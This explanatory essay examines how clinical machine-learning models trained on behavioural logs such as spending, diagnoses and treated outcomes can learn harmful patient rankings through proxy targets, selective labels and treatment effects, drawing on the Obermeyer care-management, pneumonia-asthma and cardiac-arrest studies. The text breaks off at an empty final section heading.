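# Training clinical machine learning on behavioural logs: whether models can avoid learning harmful priorities

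## What behavioural logs record and what a model learns from them

Clinical machine learning fits statistical models to medical data so that software can rank patients or suggest what to do for them. A hospital may use such a model to pick out patients for extra nursing support, and an insurer may use one to forecast how long a stay will last. Much of the data comes from behavioural logs, which are records of what clinicians, patients, insurers or users did, made during ordinary work or use. Hospitals keep these records to run and bill for services, not to measure health. For example, the entry for a blood test looks the same whether or not the patient needed the test.

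Behavioural logs are inexpensive and very large. They reflect access, habit, workload and payment as well as illness, so a model can predict them accurately and still put patients in a bad order. A clinically harmful priority is an ordering of patients or actions that leaves patients worse off than ordering them by need or expected benefit would. The question is whether a model trained on these logs can avoid learning one.

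Showing that a particular model has avoided learning harmful priorities requires evidence from outside the log. Someone has to establish need or benefit another way, for instance by examining a sample of patients or running a trial, and then find that the model's ranking leaves patients no worse off than a ranking by need would. A model has failed if it fits its log well but ranks patients harmfully, and keeps doing so however many more records of the same kind it gets. Some models avoid the harm only because someone supplied information that the log lacked. It seems fair to count those as qualified successes, though their usefulness depends heavily on whether an ordinary hospital can supply that information.

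### Whose behaviour the log holds

Behavioural logs record clinicians' orders, notes and clicks. A test order shows that a patient saw a clinician and that the clinician thought the test worth doing. Neither is equally likely for all patients. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) reports that patients of low socioeconomic status receive fewer diagnostic tests and medications for some chronic diseases. Clicks include overrides, in which a clinician rejects or alters a system's recommendation. Physicians may follow the software for some patients and override it for others.

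Behavioural logs record patients' visits, the diagnoses made at those visits, and missed appointments. Whether people seek care varies with social position, and poorer patients more often split their care between institutions with different record systems. Cross and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that allocates emergency beds partly on past diagnoses. If a patient's earlier heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the algorithm can't distinguish them from a patient who never had heart failure, so it underestimates their risk.

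Insurers record approvals, refusals, payments and paid days. The number of paid days in a nursing home reflects the insurer's coverage decisions, and the patient may have needed fewer days or more. Payment totals are also an imperfect measure of need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) describes cost as reflecting access, insurance coverage, referral patterns and clinicians' responsiveness.

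Chatbot logs record users' ratings and continued use. The nearest formal treatment concerns media platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but observes only their engagement, while the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection. Some users in the model have long sessions and get very little out of them. Depending on how the content changes, higher engagement can go with happier or unhappier users. Applying this to someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is an inference, but the company is in much the same position, because it has the rating and the return visit but usually no record of whether the advice helped.

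### What training does

Training starts from a table with one row per patient. Each row holds features, written X (age, diagnoses, earlier visits, perhaps a postcode), and a target, or label, written L, which is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The model computes a prediction for each row, and the training program measures the error, typically as the squared difference between the prediction and L. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling.

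It is possible to say exactly where this process leads. Take all the patients who share the same features, and suppose the model has to give them a single number c. Their average squared error is

E[(L − c)²] = Var(L) + (E[L] − c)²,

where E means the average and Var(L) is the spread of the logged values around that average. The spread doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c equals the average of L. If three such patients made 4, 6 and 11 visits, the best prediction is 7, whatever brought them in or kept them away. Across all feature combinations the ideal model is therefore E[L|X], the average logged value L among patients with features X.

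This is a textbook result. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive it and caution against reading the features as causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) restates it as a lemma and adds that, for yes/no targets, cross-entropy, another common error measure, leads to the probability that the logged label is "yes". Real models fall short of the ideal because their data are finite and their form is limited, but they approach E[L|X] as they improve, whatever the designer meant to measure. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes the more general point that what a model can represent, even under ideal circumstances, depends on the data, the kind of learning and the error measure.

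The designer's intention enters earlier, when someone picks the column to use as L. That column is often a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of an unrecorded one, such as spending in place of need. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the choice of proxy as a measurement step, separate from prediction. The usual test, which scores the model on patients kept out of training, checks only the prediction step because those patients' records contain the same proxy. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening, in which researchers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask which worries remain. The remaining worries tend to be about measurement.

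The same caution applies to AUROC, the score that medical papers report most often. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The patients counted as having the outcome are nearly always those for whom the log records it.

Some systems learn which actions to take, either by trial and error or from past decisions. Training makes these systems increase a number called the reward, which takes the place of the target. Someone has to choose the reward too, and may calculate it from the same logs.

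### Two patients with the same need

Suppose two patients each need 10 units of care. One lives near a clinic, has good insurance and gets 9 units, while the other gets 6. The log records the care each received. If the features distinguish the two patients, a model that predicts the logged amounts perfectly will rank the better-served patient first. A support programme that used this ranking to fill one free place would choose the patient who already gets more care.

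The other patient can still rank second even if her need is greater. If she needs 12 units and still obtains 60% of them, the log records 7.2, and she remains second. Her need would have to exceed 15 units for her to rank above a neighbour who needs 10.

Better inputs can make this worse. A model without the postcode and insurance status cannot distinguish the two original patients, so it predicts 7.5 for both and ranks them equally, which happens to be right. Deleting features is a limited fix, though, because in real data a postcode carries information about illness as well as access.

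The shortfalls of 1 and 4 units are an example of label bias, a difference between the target and the intended quantity that varies systematically between patients. The ranking is wrong because the shortfalls differ. If both patients had obtained 60%, the log would show 6 and 6, which is too low but in the right order. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names underdiagnosis and barriers to access as sources of such bias in medical data. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that mismeasured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others. This is plausible because checking predictions against the log would not reveal the bias.

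More data of the same kind will not distinguish need from access. A logged value of 6 is equally consistent with a need of 10 and 60% access, or a need of 6 and full access. Ten million more records would establish the average of 6 very precisely, but both explanations would still fit.

*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) derives a version of this for diagnoses. Given certain assumptions, the chance that a patient with particular symptoms has a recorded diagnosis is the product of two factors: the chance that someone with those symptoms has the condition, and the chance that a true case in the patient's group is diagnosed. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves every prediction about the records unchanged. For intimate partner violence, the paper cites an estimate that clinicians diagnose only about 25%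 of true cases, with rates that vary across racial groups.

Shanmugam and Pierson also offer a partial solution. If every recorded diagnosis is genuine, all true cases within a group are equally likely to be diagnosed, and the same symptoms imply the same probability of disease in every group, then the data are enough to estimate the ratio of the condition's frequency between two groups, though not its frequency in either one. Applied loosely to the two patients, an assumption that identical symptoms mean identical need would make 9 and 6 evidence of a 3 to 2 difference in access, and the patients would again count as equal. But someone has to add that assumption to the log's data on medical grounds. Shanmugam and Pierson provide tests that can detect some, but not all, violations of their assumptions.

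Other fields have the same problem. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove for a standard family of epidemic models that even a constant level of under-reporting cannot be determined from case curves alone. Finding the true number of infections requires other data, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample. In AI alignment theory, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's behaviour completely and wants to separate the person's goals from their way of pursuing them. Any goal fits the behaviour under some assumption about how the person plans, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the reasonable one. This result is much more abstract than the epidemic proof,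 and it still allows the observer to make sensible assumptions about people, but the observer cannot get those assumptions from the behaviour.

### Three gaps in a log

Multiplying need by access is a simplification. Actual logs fall short in several ways, which are worth separating because each requires different missing information.

Sometimes the log is complete and correct but records the wrong quantity. The standard example is a care-management algorithm that used health spending as its measure of need. This is probably the easiest gap to address, since a hospital that records spending may also have laboratory results or diagnoses that are closer to what the designer wanted to measure.

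In other cases, the relevant behaviour is missing from the log because the patient stayed at home or nobody ordered the test. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for patients whom an earlier decision selected, such as those who were tested. Developers who count everyone else as healthy introduce errors because, as Adebamowo and colleagues note, a negative label may then mean only that the patient was not tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how leaving untested patients out of training can also go wrong.

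Researchers took three existing models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) and trained them further on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict whether doctors then reopened or bypassed an artery within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, their AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank patients by risk, was 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models had an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478 for major adverse cardiac events within 30 days. This is below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means that patients with higher scores tended to fare better.

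The two figures measure different outcomes, so they are not a clean before-and-after comparison. But Schubert and colleagues describe a mechanism that would produce a reversal. A doctor sends a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many tested patients with normal-looking ECGs therefore have disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat normal-looking traces as dangerous. In a simulation where the score was exactly right about tested patients, its AUROC among the untested still fell to 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and disease that the ECG doesn't show. Models trained on heart attacks, which tend to leave clearer marks on the trace, kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested.

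A log can also record behaviour without the reason for it. It may show that a clinician ordered a test but not what the clinician suspected. Whether and when a test was ordered carries information apart from the result, which is called informative measurement, and a model can score well by picking up the doctor's worry. Treatment records are subject to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look bad in ways that nobody writes down, the drug will appear to be linked to death. Guerdan and colleagues note that standard causal methods cannot fully correct for this. Even without hidden confounding, treatment can mislead a model, as when a pneumonia model learned from outcomes that good care had already improved. Overrides often lack recorded reasons too, so a rejected alert may mean that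 the alert was bad or that the clinician was busy.

### Once the model is in use

After deployment, the log starts to include behaviour that the model prompted. If that behaviour is then used to train or judge the model, the result is a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, a nurse follows up, and the patient stays well. The log shows no readmission, so a successful intervention looks like a false alarm. The second is a self-fulfilling prediction, which leads to decisions that bring about the predicted outcome. A model forecasts death, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast counts as correct in the log and helps raise the model's AUROC.

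## Health spending used as a measure of need

Large American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who should have them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Companies usually keep the details of their software secret, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used product's inputs, scores and target, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. Their study is probably the clearest account of how a model can rank patients badly even when it predicts its log well.

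A health system wants to know which patients would benefit most from a place in the programme. Answering that would require estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Developers instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to forecast need. This product forecast something narrower than need, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs came from one year of insurance claims and covered age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race.

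### Equal scores and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial cover and the rest through Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

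Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

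The scores nonetheless predicted spending accurately. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the scores matched later spending in each racial group, a common fairness test, would have passed the algorithm.

Both findings hold because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Their average costs were still higher, at $8,442 against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker. A hospital that compared only the averages might have concluded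 that Black patients were getting plenty of care.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of it cannot explain the shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest travel, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour as possible causes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues don't estimate how much of the shortfall each cause explains, but the ranking is wrong whichever cause matters most.

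To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model has to forecast, and compared patients by race, which the algorithm did not use. It measures the size of the gap, and none of the retrained models closed that much of it.

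Doctors could depart from the ranking, because the score was only one part of the enrolment decision. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. When the researchers simulated enrolment by drawing patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's real enrolment rate, the share was 18.3%. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this seems too strong, because the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The simulations leave out some eligibility rules, such as the exclusion of nursing-home residents, so doctors may have had less freedom to choose patients than this comparison suggests.

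The researchers did not follow the patients who failed to get a place in the programme, so the harm to them is an inference. That inference depends on the programme helping people, as health systems widely believe it does, and on sicker patients benefiting at least as much as healthier ones.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's own data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

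| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target. The models differ in accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have had little indication that the choice of target affected this share so much.

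Even a health system that cared only about savings would have had reason to train its model on avoidable cost rather than total cost. Care-management programmes save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to the financial aim, and the model trained on total cost found less of it (18.7%) than the model trained on avoidable cost (21.5%). Looking for expensive patients was still reasonable, because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the whole industry did it. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

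After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the same sample, predictors and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

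This is a large improvement for a change to one column. Some of it was bound to happen, because the teams put a measure of health into the target and then measured success in chronic conditions. The improvement was also measured on a dataset. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues described putting an improved predictor into use as a goal for future development, which they were pursuing unpaid with the manufacturer. NIHCM, the health-care foundation that funded the study, publicised their offer to help remove bias from other algorithms for free. Neither the goal nor the offer shows that any hospital changed whom it enrolled.

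Other common tools also predict use of care. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, reviewed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Whether a patient returns depends on insurance, local resources and willingness to seek help as well as on illness. The reviewers found no validation study that compared how any of the four models performed for Black and White patients. They worked from published documents, so they identified a risk of bias but did not measure its size.

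### When a better predictor makes the ranking worse

The manufacturer's experiment changed the target and kept the same inputs. A developer who has only the proxy can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that including every available feature can do harm when there is label bias. Developers are usually advised to include them all, on the assumption that a useless feature does no harm.

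Call the patient's need N. A small model predicts the logged amount L from features X, and a larger model predicts L from X and an extra feature Z. Let d be the change in a patient's prediction when the developer adds Z. If both models are ideal, adding Z changes the average squared error against need by

E[d²] − 2E[Cov(d, N | X)].

Cov(d, N | X), the covariance between d and N among patients with the same X, is positive if the predictions tend to rise for those who need more. The other term, E[d²], equals the improvement in predicting the log. The feature therefore reduces accuracy on need by as much as it improves accuracy on the log, unless the changes in the predictions follow need closely enough to make up for it.

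The two patients in the earlier example each needed 10 units of care, but one received 9 and the other 6. Without the postcode, the model predicts 7.5 for both, and its average squared error is 2.25 against the log and 6.25 against need. With the postcode, the error against the log falls to zero, but the error against need rises to 8.5. Because both patients have the same need, the covariance is zero, and the error against need rises by the same 2.25 that the error against the log falls. The model also no longer ranks the patients equally, although their needs are equal.

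Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude from this that a feature should be left out if, among patients who are alike in the other features, it is correlated with the logged amount in one direction and with need in the other, or is uncorrelated with need. This version of the condition assumes that the prediction is linear in the feature. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Under the same assumption, the same equation implies that a feature correlated with both in the same direction still does harm if need changes with it less than half as fast as the logged amount does.

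When need and access both raise the logged amount, a feature can easily predict lower need but a higher logged amount. The paper's main example is policing. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, yet is also more likely to be arrested again. Medical spending can work in the same way. If two patients each cost $10,000 last year and one lives beside a specialist clinic, that patient was probably less ill but may well cost more next year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that the problem disappears when the proxy differs from need only by independent random noise. In that case more information helps, as the usual advice assumes.

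In the care-management problem, the log records dollars and need is measured in chronic conditions, so squared error means little. The researchers instead counted how many high-need patients each model would enrol, defining high need as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which contain synthetic values to protect confidentiality. Both models predicted future medical costs. The larger one used 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the smaller one used only the 128 for current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than the larger one.

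The comparison has limits. The larger model included race, which the commercial product left out, and the researchers removed demographics and past spending together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from dropping past spending. The test also favoured the smaller model, since its inputs were records of current illness and it was judged against recorded illness a year later. Still, the result is useful to a hospital that cannot get a better target, because dropping columns takes almost no effort.

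Developers can't easily tell which features to drop. They can compute a feature's correlation with the log, but not its correlation with need, because nobody recorded need. The smaller model dropped age along with other demographic features, and discarding age would be a mistake in many clinical problems. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring need directly in a smaller group of patients, even one too small for training, and using those measurements to choose the features. If that isn't possible, they suggest trying a range of plausible assumptions about need to see whether the choice of features changes.

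### Diagnoses as a target

The experiments on targets and on inputs both measure success by recorded chronic conditions. Illness is what the programme cares about, but recorded diagnoses, like spending, also depend on access to care. Black patients in the hospital sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19), so they may have had fewer chances of a routine diagnosis. If so, the gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions is an underestimate, and a model trained on condition counts would still rank Black patients too low. The laboratory results are a partial check, since a high blood sugar reading doesn't depend on anyone recording diabetes, though someone still has to order the test.

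An earlier study shows the same fault in predicting stroke, a target that looks entirely medical. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue that health data measure inputs and outcomes imperfectly. Wang and colleagues report that the study's significant predictors of stroke included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. They interpret these as signs that a patient uses a lot of health care.

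Colon cancer screening probably doesn't cause strokes, but it identifies people who keep appointments, and they are more likely to have a stroke recorded if they have one. A model that predicts recorded strokes will therefore give some weight to screening, which does help predict what is in the log. The model will also give lower scores to people who rarely see a doctor, some of whom have strokes that nobody records. Screening looks like a good candidate for removal under Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition, since its link with recorded stroke is positive but its link with actual stroke, among otherwise similar patients, may be close to zero or negative. Test orders can carry the same kind of information.

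*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) reports from Florida data that emergency doctors are roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in a non-Black patient, mostly because they test Black patients less often. This suggests that the records miss strokes more often for Black patients. Philip and Ozkaya could estimate the disparity because later records can reveal a stroke that the original diagnosis missed.

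How far this distorts a model depends on how common the misses are. Suppose doctors miss 5% of strokes in one group and 10% in the other. The records then hold 95 and 90 of every 100 strokes, and a model trained on them would be only slightly off. If doctors instead miss 25% and 50%, the records hold 75 and 50, and the model would badly underestimate risk in the group that doctors test less. The ratio of missed diagnoses is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to judge a target.

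Physicians' judgment, as well as patients' access to care, affects which diagnoses reach the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, find that physicians test some patients for heart attack too readily and others not readily enough, and that financial incentives alone cannot easily explain both errors. Their evidence suggests that physicians oversimplify risk and give too much weight to conspicuous symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a log of diagnosed heart attacks would underrepresent patients with less typical symptoms, even where all patients had equal access to a doctor.

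So the reply is only partly right. A count of chronic conditions was a better target than spending for the care-management programme, and the laboratory results support that judgement independently of the diagnoses. But a diagnosis could also be a poor target if doctors often miss the condition, or miss it much more often in some patients than in others. A designer can't tell whether a column is a good target from its medical name alone.

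### Recent work on choosing targets

A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the term "target specification bias" for the difference between the recorded diagnosis and the one a doctor wants to predict, which is what the diagnosis would be if every patient had timely and accurate tests. A developer who treats the two as equivalent will overestimate the model's accuracy.

Checking a model's performance separately for each group of patients doesn't solve this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses what such checks can reveal under different assumptions about how the data arose. If a model's inputs include each patient's group, and it predicts the recorded outcome as well as those inputs allow, its average prediction for each group will match that group's recorded average,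 whatever the outcome is. The care-management score passed a test of this kind on spending, but passing couldn't show whether spending was the right target.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake by forcing error rates to be equal across groups. If illness is distributed differently in two groups, even an ideal model will usually have different error rates in them, so equalizing the rates could make the predictions worse without correcting a bad target. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about how the data were produced and choose their comparisons accordingly. This is sensible, but the assumptions have to come from someone who knows how patients reach care and how clinicians record it.

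Under some recent proposals, reviewers would question the target before anyone trains a model. Adebamowo and colleagues offer ten prompts for ethics committees and journal editors, a template in which investigators justify their choice of target, and a rubric for scoring the answers. To limit paperwork, they reserve the full review for studies that make claims about matters such as clinical use, equity or particular groups of patients. They derived the framework by argument and checked it against published cases, which doesn't show whether reviewers who used it would pick better targets.

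Their most useful point is that a target is adequate only for a particular use. Total spending is a good target for an insurer forecasting next year's budget, but the care-management developers used it to decide which patients should get a nurse.

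## Outcomes changed by treatment: pneumonia and cardiac arrest

Death has some advantages over spending as a prediction target, since hospitals record it reliably and it matters to every patient. But whether a patient dies depends on treatment as well as illness, so a model trained on recorded deaths learns how dangerous a condition is under the care hospitals were giving at the time. If a hospital uses the model to change that care, the predictions may no longer hold.

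Treatment decisions can distort a ranking of patients in either direction. Good treatment made a high-risk group of pneumonia patients look safe, while withdrawing treatment after cardiac arrest can make patients who might have recovered appear to have had no chance.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could recover at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models included a logistic regression (a standard weighted sum of risk factors), a neural network and a set of if-then rules. Each used what doctors knew when a patient first came in to predict whether the patient would die.

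*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's rule-learning method produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without that care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

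A little arithmetic shows how this happens. For patients with features X, the death rate in the log is

P(death | X) = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀,

where q is the share of them who go to intensive care, r₁ is the death rate of those who go, and r₀ is the death rate of those who don't. Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 6% of them die, while 20% of the others die. The best prediction for asthmatic patients is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20%, or 6.7%. If 11% of patients without asthma die, the model ranks asthmatic patients as the safer group.

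The 6.7% figure is a good forecast as long as hospitals keep sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. Using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because an asthmatic patient at home faces a risk closer to 20%. The models could not account for intensive care because their inputs covered nothing after the patient's arrival. Adding intensive care as an input would have helped only partly. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the log contained few who did not, and doctors had probably judged those few to be milder cases.

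Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the project's datasets the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers considered the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. The network had presumably learned the same thing about asthma as the rules had, and the researchers could have corrected for that. But they worried that it might also have learned similar patterns that nobody could find by reading it. They may also have given up less accuracy than the AUROC figures suggest. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models on a measure closer to the decision, the death rate among patients each model classed as likely to survive, and all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

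Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a model that people can read. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A doctor can look at each contribution as a graph. The model was about as accurate as less readable methods, and its graph for asthma showed the same reduction in risk as the rules. A history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients get help quickly too. A doctor who spots a graph like this can set the contribution to zero or redraw the graph.

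Setting the asthma contribution to zero is a useful but limited repair, because the model then predicts the same risk for patients with and without asthma if they are otherwise alike, although asthmatic patients are at higher risk without intensive care. The log includes very few asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care, so the right value has to come from medical knowledge or another study. If a developer instead deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, related features such as wheezing can take over part of its effect.

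A doctor reading the graphs will also catch only the errors that look wrong. Asthma stood out because it appeared to lower the risk of death. Suppose another condition triples that risk in untreated patients, and good care reduces this to a 50% increase. The graph would show a modest rise in risk, which would look plausible to a doctor, and a hospital following the model would still send home patients who needed to be admitted. Correcting the visible errors therefore leaves an unknown number in place, even when the whole model can be inspected.

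### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. Many are in a coma and depend on life support, and about 70% of all those admitted die in hospital. Doctors try to judge which patients could wake up. When doctors see no chance of this, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Waking can take several days, and doctors sometimes give up on patients who would have recovered.

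The log then contains a death that matches the forecast. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it came about. Withdrawing support changed the outcome if the patient would have recovered with longer support, but only the manner of death if the patient would have died anyway. The log entry is the same in both cases, and no later record can distinguish them.

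*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examined how much this matters for a model. It uses the term "label indeterminacy" for cases in which a target is unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose a method for filling it in. The data covered 2,676 patients at one American academic hospital. Life support continued for 1,026 of them, whose outcomes were known, while doctors withdrew it from the other 1,650 (61.7%).

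The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawn patients. Four used hospital records alone:

- One left the withdrawn patients out.
- Another left them out but gave extra weight to the remaining patients who resembled them.
- A third recorded every withdrawn patient as a failure to recover.
- The fourth gave each withdrawn patient the outcome of the most similar patient who had stayed on life support.

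The other six models drew on a panel of 38 specialists, who read summaries of the withdrawn patients' cases and independently estimated each patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. Three of these models used either all the estimates, their average, or the most optimistic one. The other three, which differed slightly in method, used only patients on whom the specialists agreed.

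Each method depends on an assumption that is doubtful or impossible to check. Leaving out the withdrawn patients works only if the remaining ones are similar to them, but doctors kept the remaining patients on life support because they seemed more likely to recover. Extra weighting requires that every kind of patient had some chance of continued support, but patients with clear signs of severe brain damage had almost none. Recording all withdrawn patients as failures is accurate only if doctors were always right, which is hard to justify assuming if the model is meant to improve on their judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless describe this last method as ubiquitous in biomedical research.

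The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions differed greatly for patients whose life support had been withdrawn. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support. The model trained on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct put 52.0% of the withdrawn patients at or below this threshold, compared with 30.1% for the model trained without them and 0.6% for the model that used the most optimistic specialist's judgments. For 323 of these patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

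The models also ranked patients differently, so rescaling their probabilities would not have made them agree. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another. The model based on the most optimistic specialist gave one patient a chance of recovery above 70%, while the model that copied similar patients gave the same patient a chance below 5%. For another patient, these two models disagreed just as sharply in the opposite direction.

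The 19.6% figure somewhat overstates the choice facing a developer, because it compares the most extreme of ten predictions for each patient. Some pairs of models were much closer. For example, only four patients had a predicted chance of 1% or less in one and above 10% in the other when comparing the model that left out withdrawn patients with the model that used all the specialists' estimates. Those two models still differed near the 1% threshold, and the model that used the estimates put only 6.7% of withdrawn patients at or below it. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers coded the estimates. Specialists chose from bands such as "above 0% and up to 1%", and the researchers used the top of each band, so a patient needed only one estimate from the next band up to average more than 1%.

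*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes the simpler remedy of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It acknowledges that this leaves less data to learn from. In the cardiac-arrest records, giving these outcomes no weight would discard more than half the patients, including most of those whose prognosis doctors considered bleak. The article also suggests looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Their outcomes would be very informative, but the log contains no such cases among the kinds of patients from whom doctors always withdrew support.

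### Experts' estimates of what would have happened

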